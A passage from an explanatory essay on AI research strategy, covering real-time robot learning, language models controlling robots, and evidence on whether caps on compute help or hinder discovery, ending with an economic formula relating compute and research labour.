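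The robot responds in 165 milliseconds, which is close to a typical human reaction time. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so it advances about ten frames while the robot responds. The agent chooses an action every two camera frames, or 15 times a second, so two or three of its earlier choices have usually not taken effect yet when it makes the next one. It combines the two remedies for delay. It acts before it learns, as Travnik and his colleagues proposed, and its network receives a running average of its recent actions along with the picture.

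After practising for six hours on one robot, agents scored lower in all six games when they moved to a second robot of the same design. Scores fell most in games that depend on precise timing. In *Pong*, the agent moved its paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing. When the team let agents keep learning on the new robot in *Pong* and *Kangaroo*, their play improved again.

This is good evidence that small physical differences matter and that continued learning can deal with them, but it doesn't show that learning on one robot is the best way to do so. Every agent had practised on a single body, so nothing in its training encouraged it to tolerate variation. Robot developers commonly address this by training across many slightly different simulated bodies, which Javed and colleagues did not try. They also leave for later the comparison that matters most to their argument, between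 their agents and one with hundreds of millions of frames of practice in simulation, tested on the physical machine.

The closest thing to that comparison is a line in Carmack's slides. He reports that top simulation agents perform poorly once he adds latency, and he singles out those that learn by predicting what follows their latest action. This is probably because a delay pairs each action with the wrong consequence. If a command takes ten frames to take effect, the next few frames show the results of earlier commands, and the agent learns a false rule. BBF, the agent that reached human-level scores in two hours, trains partly on this kind of prediction. Carmack gives no figures for the loss in performance. He also reports that temporal-difference learning, the basic method these agents use to estimate future reward, tolerates delay. He wants a robust fix that does more than match a known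 delay.

Carmack treats real time and a single stream of experience as constraints worth keeping, but he lists avoiding larger experiments for too long among his missteps. He also thinks human-level play on the physical machine looks feasible, especially with a large remote processor.

### General models at the controls

Developers who ignored all this advice now have models that control robots. Language models are pretrained without a body or any need to act in real time. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Anthropic tested such models in July 2026 on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for a robot arm. The best succeeded 5.5% of the time, while a specialised robot model had scored 86%. That month, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reported that language models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly and did better when they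 supervised a previously trained controller.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, tested models on placing a block in a bowl, and the success rate rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. A Stanford laboratory then connected Astra to a humanoid robot and had it tidy a kitchen it had never seen. TechRadar's *Robots could get a 'ChatGPT moment'* quotes the laboratory as saying this took no training data from that kitchen and no additional learning.

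The broadest test so far is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It gave nine models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model attempted ten tasks, each in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot past packages without moving any. But the nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

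The set-up spared the models some of the difficulties that Brooks and Carmack care about. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller kept the robot balanced while the models wrote the code that directed it, and that the robot was moving for only a small fraction of each session. GPT-6 Astra also pauses for seconds at a time to think about its next movement. These pauses are harmless with dishes, which stay where they are, but a ball or a passing person would keep moving. An enthusiast who had Astra complete the puzzle game *Portal* avoided the problem by keeping the game paused whenever the model was thinking, which made a real-time game turn-based. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, only about two of the run's roughly 24 hours were play.

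Having to act in real time is therefore an obstacle for the largest models. Specialised robot models are far smaller and can be much faster. One of them, π0, takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second's worth of movement, but models of that size are worse at planning and at coping with unfamiliar settings. A developer who wants both speed and general ability currently has to combine two models or accept slowness. This is evidence that acting in real time is an important problem, but not that imposing this constraint early is the way to solve it.

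Better software can also recover some of the lost time. Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms, and gave it controls that let it send several commands without waiting for another round of thinking. The model was the same, but it succeeded in all ten attempts instead of five, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

Kyle Vedder, a robotics researcher who expects general methods and scale to win in robotics too, says these models don't entirely count as having been trained without bodies. He writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on first-person video recorded by people and on recordings of robots under human remote control. If so, physical experience helped, but it was other people's experience, collected in advance and not learned from in real time. Vedder still wants reinforcement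 learning for reliability, but thinks it should happen in conventional simulators built from real scenes, which is nearly the opposite of Carmack's programme.

DeepMind trains robots for factory work on a mixture of simulated and real-world data. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It ran on humanoids on two working Mercedes-Benz production lines, in Hungary and Germany, where the robots took loose metal brackets from bins and put them on trays in the order each car needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that a general model, Gemini 4 Argon, generated thousands of simulated trials from real camera recordings, and that DeepMind combined these with demonstrations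 by people and 5,000 hours of recorded handling that included touch.

The head of the company that makes the robot said that performance dropped very little after the move to the factory. In Physical Atari, by contrast, switching to an identically built robot spoiled the timing. But sorting brackets is more forgiving than *Pong*, and the model also had far more varied training. The model runs on remote servers, which adds delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, so a system can evidently do useful physical work with some latency. A DeepMind director warned that closing the remaining 4% would be difficult.

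Simulation has worked best for walking. The company Figure trained a robot to walk entirely in simulation, collecting years of practice in a few hours, and moved the result to a real robot without changes. Lee (2026) adds in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the method works less well for many other tasks. Predictions about which tasks require a richer body have also failed. The designer of a set of hard tests for humanoids expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. After a company solved both by adding more video demonstrations, he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras alone (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*).

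The best evidence for using bodies as a test comes from Robots' Last Exam, which ran nine models through the same 16 complete jobs in two ways. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* gives the results, from November 2026. When the models controlled a pair of grippers that could float anywhere, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. When they controlled a simulated robot with arms and joints that limited its reach, none of the nine completed any. On its own, the first version would have made the models look considerably more capable than they were, which is the problem Brooks warned about with tidy rooms. Both versions ran in software, however, so a simulated body was enough to expose the problem.

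### Do these systems learn on the job?

Carmack and Sutton can accept all these results and still object that the systems do not learn as they work. A person who starts work in a kitchen gets better at it, but a language model's parameters are fixed when its developer releases it, so its network would be the same after a thousand dishes. Most specialised robot models also finish learning before they are put to work. An operator remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, engineers train a model on the recordings, and the robot then performs the task.

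The strong form of this objection, that the models learn nothing after training, no longer holds. In Artificial Analysis' test, each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep whatever notes and code it wrote. Each scored attempt began from a copy of those files, so the model's later behaviour could change even though its network did not. In August 2026, the companies Generalist and Skild showed models that could carry out a task after a single human demonstration, using the demonstration as input while they acted. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, the predecessor of the model in the factories, can adapt to a new machine in a few hours. That is about as long as Javed and colleagues' agents spent relearning on their second robot.

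Some robots do change their networks through practice. In 2023, Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine had a four-legged robot learn to walk in about 20 minutes. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, applied the idea to a large model called π*0.6, improving it with reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts and on corrections from human operators. The company retrained the model between rounds of practice, so the robot wasn't learning while it acted.

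A narrower form of the objection still applies to the general models described here, because none of them continuously updates its own network from its experience at work. Whether this matters depends on how well notes can replace such updates. Notes suit facts and procedures, such as which shelf to use or how to approach a box. They seem less suited to the fine timing that Physical Atari's agents lost when they changed robots, because such timing is hard to put into words. A model that writes code can, however, record a corrected delay as a number. Notes will also run out of room or become hard to search as the work goes on if the big world hypothesis is right. But if developers are right that a large enough network already knows most of what it needs, the notes have to record only the exceptions.

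Carmack's slides describe a test that could help decide this. An agent would play eight games in sequence, then repeat the sequence twice, without being told which game it was playing. There would be no separate evaluation phase, and its score would come from the last cycle. The test would reward an agent that keeps learning new games without forgetting old ones, which Carmack says is much harder than learning them all in parallel. It could compare a frozen language model that has a notebook with an agent that updates its own network. Carmack left open whether to add a control delay or run the games in real time.

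## The view that freedom from limits drives discovery

Carmack and Sutton want an agent to live within strict limits, but neither wants to ration the experiments that produce it, and Carmack regrets having put off larger ones. Many researchers at the leading laboratories go further. They think a limit on compute does most harm at the start of a line of work, when nobody yet knows whether an idea is any good. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

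1. Nobody knows in advance how much compute a new ability will need.
2. Some abilities do not show up at all until a system has enough.
3. A researcher who works under a cap and sees nothing will usually decide that the idea was wrong, when it may only have been short of compute.
4. Once something works, people quickly find cheaper ways to do it.
5. So researchers should look for a result with all the compute they can get, and economise afterwards.

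The argument that freedom from limits drives discovery depends on abilities not growing smoothly with compute and on costs falling after a success. If abilities grew smoothly, a small experiment would show a small version of the effect, and a cap on compute would do little to slow discovery. If costs stayed high, few people could afford to use the results. Much of the evidence for the argument is therefore historical.

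### Thirty years at one million instructions a second

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, made an early version of the case in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, on a million-point picture every second. The PDP-10, the computer Stanford's AI researchers used, needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. After allowing for shortcuts, he put the gap at about 100,000 times.

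Researchers were therefore looking for answers that needed very little computing, with no evidence that such answers existed. Moravec compared this with designing the ideal aeroplane from first principles. An engineer with a powerful enough engine can fly a bad aeroplane and learn about lift and turbulence from it.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy wrote that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers might reach it if programmed well enough. He allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase. McCarthy looks partly right about ideas, since today's models rely on network designs that nobody had in 1976. But nobody has come close to human-level intelligence on a computer of that era, such as the PDP-10.

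Moravec (1998) wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs kept running at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). A machine of that speed cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the middle of that decade and $1,000 in 1990. Because funding had shrunk and the number of research groups had grown, the field used falling prices to buy cheaper machines for more people instead of faster ones.

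Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Over forty years, chess programs went from hopeless to world champion while the number of positions they could examine rose ten-million-fold. The rest of the field caught up after 1990, when the computing power available to each program began to double every year. Faster machines also changed which methods worked best. At 10 MIPS, good programs for reading printed text used hand-built feature detectors. Above 100 MIPS, programs that learned from examples replaced them.

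The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). One was that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because these seemed to depend on processor speed, and had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Progress in chess, vision and speech would therefore follow the hardware, but this was little evidence about the other problems. The criticism was fair in 1998, but later history favours Moravec. Understanding language requires an enormous amount of knowledge, and the programs that acquired it did so by training on a very large scale.

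Hanson also pointed out that if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, a funder should sack most researchers and give their machines to the rest. Moravec responded with a small model. He assumed a fixed budget, computer costs that halve every year, and a human-level AI that needs 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would each have a powerful enough machine in year 20. If the funder kept only 125 researchers and spent the savings on hardware, they could have one in year 17, and if it kept only ten, in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

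So even a laboratory with no caps has to divide its budget between running large experiments and running many. The best split depends on how much discovery relies on compute and how much on people, which economists have since tried to estimate.

The researchers Moravec describes had not chosen their limit, either. He attributes it mainly to necessity, and partly to habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been enough. Researchers who have only ever had a 1-MIPS computer can't test an idea on a faster one, but those who cap their computing power deliberately can lift the cap for one trial. The history is therefore better evidence that scarce computing power or a forgotten limit hinders progress than that a cap does when researchers regularly check it.

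### What the bitter lesson is about

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a similar pattern in four fields. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. Search combined with learning by self-play did much the same in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less. In vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features with networks that assume little more than convolution and a few kinds of invariance.

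Sutton argues that researchers treat the available compute as fixed. Building in what they know about a problem then gives them an advantage, and it is satisfying. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, much more compute becomes available. The hand-built parts stop helping and can even get in the way, while search and learning keep improving. Sutton thinks these are the two methods that can grow without obvious limit.

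Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues against building human knowledge into AI systems, though people often cite it against any kind of restriction. It is compatible with bounded agents like those in Sutton's research, provided their methods improve when they get a faster computer. Carmack's joystick robot could meet this condition as well as a system running in a data centre could.

The essay bears on caps indirectly. Sutton says that if compute were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to do better. A laboratory that holds its compute at a low level for years creates that condition for its own staff, which gives them a reason to hand-craft solutions that may not last. This applies less to a cap on data, because researchers can use more compute instead. Those who worked under the two-hour Atari cap used more compute for each step of play.

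Large language models also aren't a pure example of what Sutton recommends. He wants agents that can discover as people do, not agents that contain what people have discovered, which pretraining on human writing supplies in large part. Deep Blue also used human knowledge. Moravec notes that grandmasters helped tune how it scored positions, and that it had a large store of openings and endgames.

A week after Sutton's essay, Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. People had designed convolutional networks to recognise objects anywhere in a picture, and they still chose the network and training method for each problem and assembled and labelled the training data. When they hadn't built in something important, such as the ability to recognise a colour under different lighting, networks could make absurd mistakes.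 One network took a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no human driver would make because stop signs are red.

Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including this labour and the electricity. A self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain uses 20. He also thought that training was becoming too expensive for universities, and that this was not a sustainable way to make progress.

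Brooks was right that the cost would become too high for universities, but progress continued without them. His point about ingenuity still holds to some extent. In the talk *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, AI researcher Sara Hooker (2026) estimates that fewer than 5,000 people know how to train frontier models at scale, and says much of what they know consists of recipes passed between practitioners. However, her company, Adaption, has built a system that searches for such recipes automatically, and she reports that its recipes beat those chosen by the company's own researchers across models of several sizes. If this internal result holds elsewhere, search may also replace the skill that Brooks said researchers had merely relocated.

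Samuel Albanie, who evaluates models at Google, draws on his own experience to support Sutton's view in *Reflections on 2025*. He had spent months designing specialised vision networks at Oxford when a simple system with far more pretraining compute made them obsolete in early 2021. Albanie now believes what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything", and expects the hardware due in the next few years to be vastly more powerful than the computing clusters of 2025.

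### The idea that waited for hardware

Neural networks are the best example of a good idea that researchers undervalued because they lacked the compute to make it work. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a network, to 1963, and notes that it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. Researchers had convolutional networks by 1982 and trained them with backpropagation in 1989. Yet the field did not widely accept deep networks as promising until about three decades after most of these parts were in place.

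Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. Neural networks need many multiplications that can be done at the same time. Ordinary processors of the period carried out instructions one after another and could fetch only a little data at a time, so training a network with many layers was not feasible. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, could do these multiplications in parallel. Researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s, and image recognition improved as the networks grew deeper.

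This also shows how quickly the resources needed for a task can fall. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Similarly, in Atari research, Agent57 used 41 years of play, while the later MEME used 75 days.

But Hooker doesn't conclude that researchers should simply have more compute. She defines a "hardware lottery" as a case in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. The available hardware held neural networks back for decades but now favours them, because chip makers design their products around the multiplications these networks use. Developing a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years, so makers cater to methods that already have customers.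 Capsule networks, an alternative design for vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that hardware built for transformers, the standard design for language models, may similarly lead researchers to neglect diffusion models, which generate text by gradual refinement.

This undermines the idea that researchers at a rich laboratory are free to explore. They can try almost anything that suits their chips, but ideas that don't are at a heavy disadvantage. Fashion also limits what researchers try, a problem Carmack raised when he announced his partnership with Amii and described the field as rich in compute but ruled by fashion. Adding compute makes a popular idea work better, which attracts more people to it.

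It is less clear that spending caps would solve this problem. A cap wouldn't make capsule networks run faster on a graphics chip, and a team with little money is more likely to buy whatever hardware is cheap and common. Hooker proposes making it cheaper to try different combinations of hardware, software and algorithm, which calls for more spending on unfashionable work. She also concedes that it is hard to know whether any particular failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

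Researchers with ample compute may also keep pursuing a mediocre idea for too long, because more compute nearly always improves the result a little. This is the opposite of the mistake in the argument, where researchers under a cap may abandon a good idea too early.

### What more compute reliably buys

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI turned this steady improvement into formulas. They measured a language model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the model's size, its training data or its compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their advice for spending a growing budget. If $C$ is compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of data, then

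$$C \approx 6ND, \qquad N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.4 times larger and use about 1.9 times as much data. Later work moved the balance back towards data, but the original advice encouraged very large models such as GPT-3. In the paper's experiments, larger models also reached a lower loss on the same amount of data. Increasing model size therefore provides some of the sample efficiency that supporters of caps care about, and a tight cap on compute would hide this effect.

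The formulas weaken the claim that nobody can know in advance how much compute is needed, because developers can use them to predict the loss of a large model from much smaller ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the formulas have held as models grew by six orders of magnitude. They describe an observed pattern, however, and could fail at larger scales.

The returns also look poor on paper. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, and notes that it grows as roughly the twentieth root of compute:

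$$\text{accuracy} \propto C^{1/20}$$

Doubling accuracy would then take $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute. Developers kept scaling anyway and got much more useful models, which suggests that small improvements in loss can bring large improvements in ability. The formulas do not predict which abilities will appear, or when. The argument against caps therefore still holds in a narrower form, which is that developers can forecast a model's loss but have to build the model to find out what it can do.

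People may misjudge a larger model even after it is built. Gwern (2022) recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many researchers considered GPT-3 a waste in 2020 because it was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 but scored only moderately better on benchmarks. Two years later, few people thought so.

A model can also improve as the scaling laws predict without becoming a good product. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains matched those laws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

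A threshold is a reason to avoid caps only until a system crosses it. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 forum post, argues that before about 2019 AI systems were too small for many new ideas to work at all. It predicts that, now that they are large enough, the main bottleneck will be researchers' time to think of experiments and run them. On that view, a cap would have been disastrous in 1990 but might do little harm today if it still allowed a reasonably large model.

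### Small models that followed large ones

Hooker extends the case against ever-larger training runs in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She points out that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, though each smaller model has less than a twentieth as many parameters. She credits much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as training on examples of instructions and having a model reason step by step before it answers.

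Supporters of finding a result first and shrinking it later can cite the same evidence, since large models came first and smaller ones matched them later. An audience member at Hooker's 2026 talk pointed out that small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, a process called distillation. A small model trained this way depends on someone having built the large one. Hooker accepted that frontier models are still large, but she predicts that laboratories will not make their pretrained models another four times larger with the current type of network, because using the compute elsewhere improves models more. Laboratories could shift compute to those other uses without using less overall.

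Laboratory researchers were already divided along these lines in 2025. Albanie thinks the past few years have vindicated Moravec. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying "We need to go back to the age of research". The two views are compatible if the next advance needs both a new idea and a lot of compute to show that the idea works.

### The mathematical results of 2026

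The frontier models that proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026 came from developers who increased compute without waiting for more efficient methods. Their success is consistent with the view that developers should scale up first and improve efficiency later. But compute was not the only thing that had changed in the preceding years, so the proofs are not enough to establish that it was the cause.

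Developers changed how they used compute as well as how much they had. After pretraining, they now give models large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they let the finished models think for much longer before responding. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, introduced this combination in 2024, and its scores rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the time spent thinking. GPT-4.5 relied mainly on more pretraining, and OpenAI soon withdrew it. This suggests that more pretraining alone would not have produced the proofs, but it doesn't show how much each ingredient contributed. To measure that, a laboratory would have to apply the new training methods to models of several sizes, give each the same time to think, and test them all on the same open problems.

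Even then the division would be somewhat artificial, because the new methods are themselves ways of using compute. Reinforcement learning is a form of learning and long deliberation is a form of search, the two methods Sutton expected to keep improving with scale. A team with a modest budget might have thought of using them this way, but it would have struggled to show how far the idea could go. A strict cap on thinking time would probably have ruled out some of the proofs, while a moderate cap on the size of the pretrained model might have mattered less.

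Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this approach. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, so a model can make a vast number of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. A robot learning to load a real dishwasher may break plates when it fails, and adding processors does not shorten each attempt.

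## Whether scarce computing power makes researchers more inventive

A third view is that moderate limits help researchers and severe ones harm them. Most of the evidence comes from studies of innovation in companies, where it is easy to find groups with different amounts of money, time and staff. AI research offers fewer cases to compare, so people who study it have instead estimated how much compute past inventions needed and how far research effort can make up for a shortage of chips.

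### An optimum in the middle

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, used survey data from 264 departments of two multinational companies to study slack, meaning resources beyond the minimum a department needs to do its work. Departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated most, a pattern known as an inverted U. They argued that slack lets people try things that may fail but also weakens discipline over projects. In *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997), they attributed the lower innovation at high levels of slack to complacency and lax controls.

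The data came from surveys at only two companies, so *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation* (Terry Mousa and Chowdhury, 2014) repeated the study with the accounts of US listed companies from 1993 to 2011. It found a similar relationship, which held even during economic downturns. But it measured innovation by spending on research and development, which is an input to innovation rather than a result.

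The broadest summary is *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints* by Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg (2019). They searched leading management journals for work published after 2000, screened 3,901 publications and kept 145 studies with relevant evidence. They distinguished input constraints, which limit resources such as time, money and staff, from process constraints, which prescribe how people work, and output constraints, which set requirements for the result. A cap on compute or data is an input constraint.

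Studies of input constraints have produced conflicting results. Some found that companies with more spare resources applied for more patents and launched more products. Others found that spare resources discouraged exploration, or that entrepreneurs with little funding put what they already had to new uses. In one set of experiments, just thinking about scarcity made people less likely to fixate on a familiar solution. Several studies that looked for an inverted U, in which a moderate level of constraint works best, found one, including studies of time pressure and creativity at work.

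Acar and colleagues propose that many of the conflicting studies looked at different parts of the same curve. Studies would find that limits help people with far too many resources and hurt people with far too few. This explanation is reasonable, but it can fit almost any result unless someone works out in advance where the peak lies. Acar and colleagues also found little direct evidence on why input constraints have the effects they do.

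The curve is hard to apply to AI research because it has no units, so a laboratory with a thousand chips cannot use it to work out whether it has too many or too few. The departments in Nohria and Gulati's survey also all belonged to large, functioning companies, whereas one AI project can have millions of times more compute than another. And the studies counted things such as patents, new products and creative ideas, most of which were probably modest improvements.

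Acar and colleagues conclude in their review that the best level of constraint is lower for radical projects than for incremental ones. If AGI requires radically new methods, this supports having few limits. If the task is to make a known method cheaper, a tighter limit may be useful. People also respond better to a limit they see as a challenge than to one they see as an attempt to control them. Researchers who choose their own cap are probably more likely to see it as a challenge, but the review offers little evidence on this because it defines constraints as externally imposed.

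### What published inventions needed

Checking how much computing power past inventions used is the most direct way to find out which of them a cap would have prevented. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the calculations in the experiments from the paper that introduced it and noted how powerful the hardware was.

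Some advances, such as the transformer, took little computing power to develop. The transformer's inventors trained every model in their paper on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Barnett puts the total for all of the paper's training runs, including those that tested the design with parts removed or changed, at 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have fitted under various caps:

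- A cap on total operations equal to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half.
- A cap on hardware of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would also have allowed about half.

Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so they could be checked without training a model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, although the tests were short.

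Barnett concludes that caps on compute are unlikely to dramatically slow the invention of new methods. The compute figures could be wrong in either direction. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the inventions built on, later tests that confirmed the inventions worked in larger models, and anything that closed laboratories kept to themselves. But the researchers had no strong reason to save compute, and some could probably have reached the same result with less.

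A fixed cap would also become tighter over time. Among inventions that took a meaningful amount of computation, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued to 2028, the typical invention would use hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s, over a hundred times the eight-chip cap. But researchers tend to use the chips they have, so the computation they need may be growing more slowly than the computation they use.

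Barnett notes that the analysis could not capture the possibility that "scarcity breeds creativity." Researchers under a cap might run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and turn to inventions that take less computing power to develop and are more useful for small systems. This is plausible, but it doesn't mean that scarcity speeds up progress overall, because a laboratory could become very good at making small models efficient while learning little about what large ones can do.

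### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett's count gives every invention equal weight. A cap that allowed half of them would do little damage if it blocked the minor ones, but a lot if it blocked the few that produced most of the gains.

Researchers measure a gain by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. If the old method takes 100 units and the new one takes 10, the gain is tenfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used hundreds of past models to estimate that the combined gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

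In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They built a small transformer and swapped out its components one at a time. Most of the components less than doubled the model's efficiency. Together, the changes they tested made it 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so they partly overlap. Including published estimates for other changes, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76, almost 300 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

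The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend held up to the training budgets of 2023, the transformer would have a 352-fold advantage.

The other large change corrected the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which put most of any extra compute into a model's size instead of its training data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla after the model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, and that everything else they tested or took from earlier studies was worth a factor of 2.6.

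The product of the three figures is about 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limited compute makes it harder both to benefit from improvements and to discover them, because the best ones can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

Chinchilla supports this conclusion better than the transformer does. The transformer was already well ahead at small scale, and its inventors found it with a few chips, so a team under a tight cap could have found it too, though it couldn't have known how valuable the transformer would become. Kaplan's recipe and Chinchilla's are almost equally efficient at the scale Kaplan's team tested, and the difference appears only in larger models. Later researchers traced the original mistake partly to the small models used in the experiments.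 A cap would have made that mistake harder to notice.

The estimate depends heavily on extrapolation. The team's largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the trend lines start at about 10<sup>16</sup> operations, about a millionth of the 2023 budget. Researchers have put less work into scaling up LSTMs than transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become an important part of training.

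The finding by Gundlach and colleagues also appears to conflict with *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that changes in how performance scales with compute had contributed very little to progress, but the two results may be compatible. Gundlach and colleagues found one abrupt change, when transformers replaced LSTMs, and almost none among the transformers they compared. The statistical model in the other paper allowed scaling to change gradually from year to year, so it could easily have missed a single jump.

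Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from Gundlach's group that pretraining methods improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. Over ten years, those rates would compound to about 58-fold and 9,500-fold. Small-scale research has therefore made real progress, but much less than the frontier rate suggests.

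### How far researchers can replace compute

Even if a cap hides some improvements, researchers might make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a formula that they also use for factories:

$$Y = \left(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the speed of progress, $K$ is the compute available for experiments and $L$ is the amount of research labour. All three equal 1 at today's levels. The weight on compute is $a$, and $\rho$ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes. If $\rho$ is negative, either input can become a bottleneck, and a more negative value makes the bottleneck worse.

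Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through the case where $a = 0.5$ and $\rho = -0.2$. Suppose a laboratory has unlimited researchers but no extra compute. As $L$ grows, $L^{-0.2}$ shrinks towards zero and drops out of the formula:

$$Y = \left(0.5 \times 1\right)^{1/(-0.2)} = 0.5^{-5} = 32$$

Progress could therefore be up to 32 times as fast, but no faster. The same formula shows what happens if the laboratory keeps its researchers and loses half its compute:

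$$Y = \left(0.5 \times 0.5^{-0.2} + 0.5\right)^{-5} \approx 0.70$$

It keeps about 70% of its speed. With a tenth of the compute, it keeps about 28%.

In this formula, more compute always means faster progress, so it cannot produce an inverted U on its own. If a cap on compute makes people more inventive, that has to appear as an increase in $L$, as though the team had gained researchers. To progress as fast as before with half the compute, the same team would have to do the work of 2.2 times as many people. With a tenth, it would have to do the work of 81 times as many. Below one thirty-second, no increase in $L$ would be enough.

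These numbers change with $\rho$:

| $\rho$ | Top speed with unlimited labour | Speed with half the compute | Speed with a tenth | Labour needed to offset losing half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No limit | 73% | 46% | 1.6 times |
| 0 | No limit | 71% | 32% | 2 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 70% | 28% | 2.2 times |
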